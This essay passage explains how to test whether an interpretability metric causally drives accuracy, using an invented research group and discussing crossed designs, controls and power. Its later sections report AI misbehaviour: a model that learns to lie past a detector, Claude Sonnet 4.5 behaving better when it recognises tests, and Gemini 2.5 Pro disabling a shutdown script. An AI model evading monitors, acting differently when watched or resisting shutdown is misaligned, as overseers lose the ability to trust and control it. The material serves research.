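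The checks raised the average cost from about 15 cents per question to about $12, which is still small compared with the cost of most research. A more serious limitation is that synthetic data can only test for problems the agents thought to include. If an unrecorded feature of the training runs affects both S and accuracy, the code could pass every test and still give the wrong answer on the real data.

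## What evidence would justify the causal claim?

The invented group has never changed S without also changing the training method. To find out whether the method works by raising S, the group needs to vary the two separately. It can train with the baseline or the new method, in each case either leaving S alone or setting it to its value under the other method. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025), a review of open problems in causal inference, suggests this crossed, or factorial, design when researchers can set the mediator (here, S) directly.

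These are the average accuracies the group should expect if S carries all of the six-point gain, half of it or none:

| Training | S | All (%) | Half (%) | None (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.40, left alone | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Baseline | 0.60, raised | 76 | 73 | 70 |
| Method | 0.40, held down | 70 | 73 | 76 |
| Method | 0.60, left alone | 76 | 76 | 76 |

The group already has the results in the top and bottom rows. These results are the same in all three cases, so the group can't use them to tell the cases apart.

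The two new conditions may give different estimates of how much S matters. If both gave 70%, S would help only in networks trained with the new method. If both gave 76%, either raising S or the rest of the method would be enough on its own to produce the gain. When the estimates differ, the group should report both results instead of a single share, as with the aspirin in Pearl's example.

Because 0.40 and 0.60 are averages, it would be better to give each seed the value of S it reached under the other method, as in the crossover design. Otherwise the experiment could miss a case in which the method raises S mostly in runs where a higher S does harm.

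The group also has to decide whether to set S during training or in a finished network. Class-selective units seem to help networks early in training and matter less later, so an experiment that edited only finished networks would miss most of their role.

### Ruling out side effects

Whatever the group does to raise S may also affect accuracy in some other way. One check is to use the same method to hold S at the value it would have had anyway. If accuracy changes, the method has a side effect. Unchanged accuracy is only weak evidence that it has none, because a penalty that pulls S toward a target does little when S is already there.

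A better check is to raise S by two unrelated means. The group might add a reward for high S to the training loss and, in separate runs, insert a fixed transformation between two layers. If both bring the baseline's accuracy to about 76%, a skeptic would have to argue that two different side effects happened to be the same size. If the reward gives 76% and the transformation gives 71%, the value of S alone doesn't determine accuracy. The reward may have raised accuracy in another way, the transformation may have hurt it, or the two may have changed different parts of S.

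Setting S to several values shows how accuracy depends on it. If the relationship is linear and S accounts for the whole gain, each 0.05 added to S should raise accuracy by 1.5 points. In the earlier model where S is a mediator, accuracy should instead jump by six points when S passes 0.5. If accuracy rises by the same amount whatever value S is set to, including 0.40, the cause is probably the intervention itself and not S. Even if accuracy rises steadily with S, some doubt would remain, because a stronger reward may have stronger side effects.

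When lowering S reduces accuracy, the group can try to restore S while leaving the rest of the intervention in place. Suppose the group lowers S by deleting part of the network's activations, and accuracy falls from 76% to 70%. It then adds back only the part that S depends on. If accuracy returns to 76%, the other deleted information was not responsible for the loss. If accuracy reaches only 71%, most of the loss probably came from other damage. Elazar and colleagues used this kind of test when they gave BERT back the correct part-of-speech tags.

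### A comparison that should not matter

The group should also intervene on a comparison metric that the method shifts but that should not affect accuracy. The choice of comparison can determine the result, as *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) found in a study of how language models explain their answers.

The models answered multiple-choice questions that began with a sentence saying a domain expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. The models rarely mentioned the cue when they explained their answers, and Eftekharizadeh wanted to know whether the computation behind the explanation used it anyway.

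In one model, a direction in the activations recovered the cue almost perfectly (R² = 0.95). Intervening along that direction changed the model's next-word probabilities during the explanation more than intervening along a random direction with matching geometry, which would usually pass for a successful control. Eftekharizadeh also fitted a direction by the same procedure after shuffling the cue labels, so it carried no information about which option the cue had named. This direction reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, leaving only 24% to 39% that could be specific to the cue.

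The hypothetical group could compute a comparison metric, C, by applying the formula for S to the same activations with shuffled image labels. Suppose the method also raises C. If raising C directly takes the baseline's accuracy from 70% to 74%, and raising S takes it to 76%, then at most two of the six points gained by raising S are specific to S.

The two interventions also need to be about the same size. A fourth model in Eftekharizadeh's study passed the shuffled-label test on one measure, but the real and comparison edits had changed its activations by different amounts. The size of the edit could therefore explain that result. The group should report how much each intervention changed both the network and S.

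To rule out luck, the group should confirm the result on new networks, using a plan fixed in advance. Eftekharizadeh used one set of questions to develop each test, another to choose the remaining settings and a third for a single final analysis. Eftekharizadeh also fixed the strength of each intervention, because increasing it until the output changed would have been another way of searching for a result. Even a successful confirmation would not reveal a side effect that always accompanies the intervention.

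### How many runs does it take?

Accuracy varies between runs, so a small effect is easy to miss. If σ is the standard deviation of accuracy among runs in the same condition, the number of runs per condition needed for an 80% chance of detecting a difference d at the 5% level is about

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/d²

In the invented runs, σ is one point. The formula gives 16 runs per condition to detect a one-point effect and 63 to detect a half-point effect. The group should add one run per condition in either case because it has to estimate σ. With four runs per condition, it could not reliably detect an effect smaller than about 2.4 points.

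Using the same seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed. If a seed's accuracy in one condition has a correlation of 0.75 with its accuracy in the other, 18 seeds are enough to detect a half-point effect, for a total of 36 runs instead of 128. This reduction disappears if changing S early in training makes the two runs diverge so much that their accuracies are no longer correlated.

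Failing to detect an effect doesn't show that there isn't one. Suppose an experiment finds that raising S adds 0.1 points to baseline accuracy. With four runs per condition, the 95% confidence interval is roughly −1.6 to +1.8 points, so S could still account for 30% of the gain. With 64 runs per condition, the interval is about −0.25 to +0.45, which limits S's share to about 8%.

Even that limit applies only to this way of raising S in baseline training. Eftekharizadeh argues that a failed test shows only that an effect is "not established" for the route tested, since the variable could act through another. This rule is sensible for a single test with a weak signal, but if several precise experiments changed S in different ways and all found almost no effect, it would be reasonable to doubt that S matters much.

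These calculations also assume that the group chose the number of runs in advance. A group that keeps adding runs until the result is significant will get too many false positives. For interpretability experiments, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* provides confidence intervals that remain valid when researchers check the results as they come in and stop early.

### Wording the conclusion

"Our method improves accuracy by increasing alignment" is too strong for the group's present evidence. What it should write instead depends on which experiments it has run:

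| Evidence | A conclusion it supports |
|---|---|
| The original eight runs | "Runs with higher S were more accurate (r = 0.85), but S did not track accuracy among runs of the same method." |
| Raising S in baseline training | "Raising S from 0.40 to 0.60 by two different means increased baseline accuracy by about three points." |
| The crossed design with its supporting tests | "About half of the method's six-point gain depended on the rise in S, assuming our interventions affected accuracy only through S." |

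The last two conclusions use invented results from the case where half the gain comes through S. All three conclusions refer to S instead of alignment because none of these experiments shows that S measures alignment.

Joshi and colleagues match verbs to kinds of evidence. "Predicts" and "correlates with" suit observations, while "affects" and "is sufficient for" suit interventions. They reserve "encodes", "computes" and "is responsible for" for stronger evidence. They also accept "mediates" for an ordinary intervention, but the group's claim needs stronger evidence than that, because an experiment that only raises S in baseline training doesn't show that any of the method's gain passes through S.

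Researchers who ran a pilot audit of claims in machine learning papers cite a 2026 paper by Kramár and others, on using probes to monitor AI systems in production, as a model of careful wording. Kramár and others write that probes "may be promising" and describe where probes fail, without claiming to explain what the model computes. The audit found that an average of 35% of the claims in applied papers were worded more strongly than the evidence supported, compared with 64% in papers on finding circuits. The first figure comes from only seven papers, but the difference is plausible because a paper that judges a system by its performance has less need for words like "encodes".

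### Stating the assumptions

Even the most careful of these conclusions depends on an assumption about the interventions. Lin and Liu want any interpretability paper that makes a causal claim to disclose five things. For the invented group, the entries might look like this:

| Disclosure | What the group might write |
|---|---|
| Whether the claim is causal, stated in the abstract | "We claim that part of the accuracy gain passes through S." |
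| The identification strategy | "We varied the training method and S separately, using the same seeds in every condition." |
| The assumptions, with reasons for believing them | "Our ways of changing S affect accuracy only through S. They did not slow training or change the size of the weights." |
| A stress test | "We repeated the experiment with a second way of changing S and with a comparison metric." |
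| What changes if an assumption fails | "If our reward for high S also improves accuracy in another way, S accounts for less than half the gain. The method still raises accuracy by six points." |

The last entry is useful because it separates the result a reader can rely on from the explanation, which is less certain.

Lin and Liu borrow the idea from economics, where researchers usually state early in a paper what would have to be true for their data to show a causal effect. Economists still argue about those assumptions, but readers know what is in dispute. Lin and Liu don't require researchers to adopt economists' methods or any particular theory of causation.

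They consider the objection that such statements could become boilerplate, and reply that reviewers should check whether the assumptions and tests have real content. That would help, but reviewers may not know enough about a new metric to notice a missing assumption. Disclosing an assumption doesn't make it true. The main benefit is that other researchers can test it without first working out what it was.

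### When a correlation is enough

Some uses of a metric require it to predict accuracy but not to affect it. An engineer might stop a training run when S stops rising, use S to choose between models, or watch S for signs that a deployed model is getting worse.

The engineer needs to test S on the kind of decision it will inform. For example, S can't help anyone choose among the invented runs of a single method. To use S for early stopping, the engineer would need evidence that it tracks accuracy during a single run, which the group's data don't provide.

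A metric that predicts accuracy well can also stop predicting it once someone optimizes the metric. If S has no effect on accuracy, an engineer can still use it to choose between finished runs, but training a network to raise S won't make the network more accurate.

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) gives the example of a lie detector that recognizes only explicit admissions in a model's reasoning, such as "I should lie now". It could do very well on a benchmark full of such admissions but fail to catch a model that deceives strategically. Training a model to avoid setting off the detector could create the same problem, since the model might learn to lie without writing the admissions.

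A metric that predicts an outcome can stop predicting it when conditions change, even if nobody optimizes for the metric. The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better than ordinary probes on unfamiliar data, because the autoencoders' features seemed easier to interpret. This was mostly false. Anyone who relies on a predictive metric should keep checking it against the outcome, especially after changing the model, the data or the way they use the metric.

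### When nobody can run the experiment

The most practical objection to the crossed design is the number of training runs it needs: four conditions with 64 runs each would require 256. That is manageable for a small image classifier but impossible for a large language model that a company trains once. Joshi and colleagues accept that interventions take a lot of resources even in finished models, since each one requires many trials and people may have to interpret the outputs.

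Researchers can use less compute by testing smaller models, fine-tuning several copies of one trained model, or editing activations without retraining. Each option narrows the conclusion they can draw. For example, Yin and Steinhardt's results on induction heads showed that a test on a small model can give the wrong answer for a large one. If even these options take too much compute, researchers can still publish their method and report the result as a correlation.

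A second objection is that researchers cannot set some metrics to a chosen value. The group may be able to shift S but not fix it at 0.60. For such cases, Imai and colleagues propose encouragement designs, in which researchers randomly assign an intervention that tends to change the mediator, here S, and use that assignment to estimate the mediator's effect.

Suppose the group adds a weak reward for high S to half of its baseline runs, chosen at random. Average S rises by 0.05 and average accuracy by 1.5 points. If the relationship is a straight line, the estimated effect of S is

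1.5/0.05 = 30 points per unit of S

Raising S by 0.20 would then add six points, which would account for the whole gain. A gentle push may be less likely to have side effects than forcing S to an exact value, which is one reason Imai and colleagues recommend the approach. But the estimate is still valid only if the push affects accuracy only through S, and it applies only to runs in which the push moved S. Scaling up from 0.05 to 0.20 also multiplies the sampling error by four. With 64 runs in each half, the 95% confidence interval for the six-point estimate would be roughly 4.6 to 7.4 points, even if the group knew the effect of the push on S exactly.

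If the group can't change S even slightly, it may have to rely on mediation analysis. *Establishing a causal chain* reserves that approach for processes that are easy to measure but hard to manipulate, and advises caution even then. Hidden traits that raise both S and accuracy would again be a problem.

The metric itself may sometimes be the problem. If every way of raising it also changes much of the rest of the network, researchers would learn more by studying something they can change on its own, such as the activations in one layer, even if the resulting explanation sounds less general.

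### Do useful results need a mechanism?

Nanda and colleagues object more fundamentally, having given up on completely reverse-engineering neural networks. They now favor "pragmatic interpretability", in which researchers choose a measurable task that stands in for a goal they care about and use whatever method works. Barez and colleagues list this approach as one of six main orientations in interpretability research.

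The essay's leading example comes from Anthropic's 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behavior had fallen to 0%, partly because the model had become better at recognizing tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They discovered that the original result was misleading without needing a full account of how the model recognizes tests.

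Nanda and colleagues also describe their own difficulties with a diagnostic metric. In 2024 they spent much of their time on sparse autoencoders and measured progress by how accurately these networks reconstructed a model's activations. The metric improved, but they couldn't tell what the improvement meant for practical use. They learned more by testing the autoencoders on specific tasks.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it carries over to the real goal. To know when it will, researchers have to rule out other explanations for the success under which it would not carry over. Joshi and colleagues cite the poor performance of sparse autoencoder probes on new data as an example of what happens when researchers don't do this. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a sympathetic review of the pragmatic position, makes the related criticism that the harder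 researchers optimize for a stand-in task, the more likely it is to diverge from the goal.

The two sides disagree less than this exchange suggests. Nanda and colleagues warn about the same drift, and advise researchers to keep looking for ways their task could diverge from the goal and to test on different data. Their own work includes causal experiments. When Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that was supposed to shut it down, they read its reasoning and suspected that conflicting instructions to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown had confused it. They changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, and the model always complied. This gave good evidence about the cause of the behavior without any analysis of the model's internals.

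The Sonnet 4.5 experiment was also an intervention and, like forcing S to a chosen value, it may have had other effects. The 8% figure shows how the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, but only if subtracting the direction had no other effect on its behavior. Even without that assumption, the experiment supports the more modest conclusion that the 0% result depended on something the researchers could change inside the model.

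The pragmatic position is persuasive as advice about what to study. Many useful methods have no known mechanism, and the invented group could publish its six-point gain without mentioning S. But the pragmatic position adds no support to the mechanism claim, and some practical decisions depend on that claim. If the group wants to build its next method around raising S, the simplest useful experiment is to raise S in baseline training and see whether accuracy changes from 70%.
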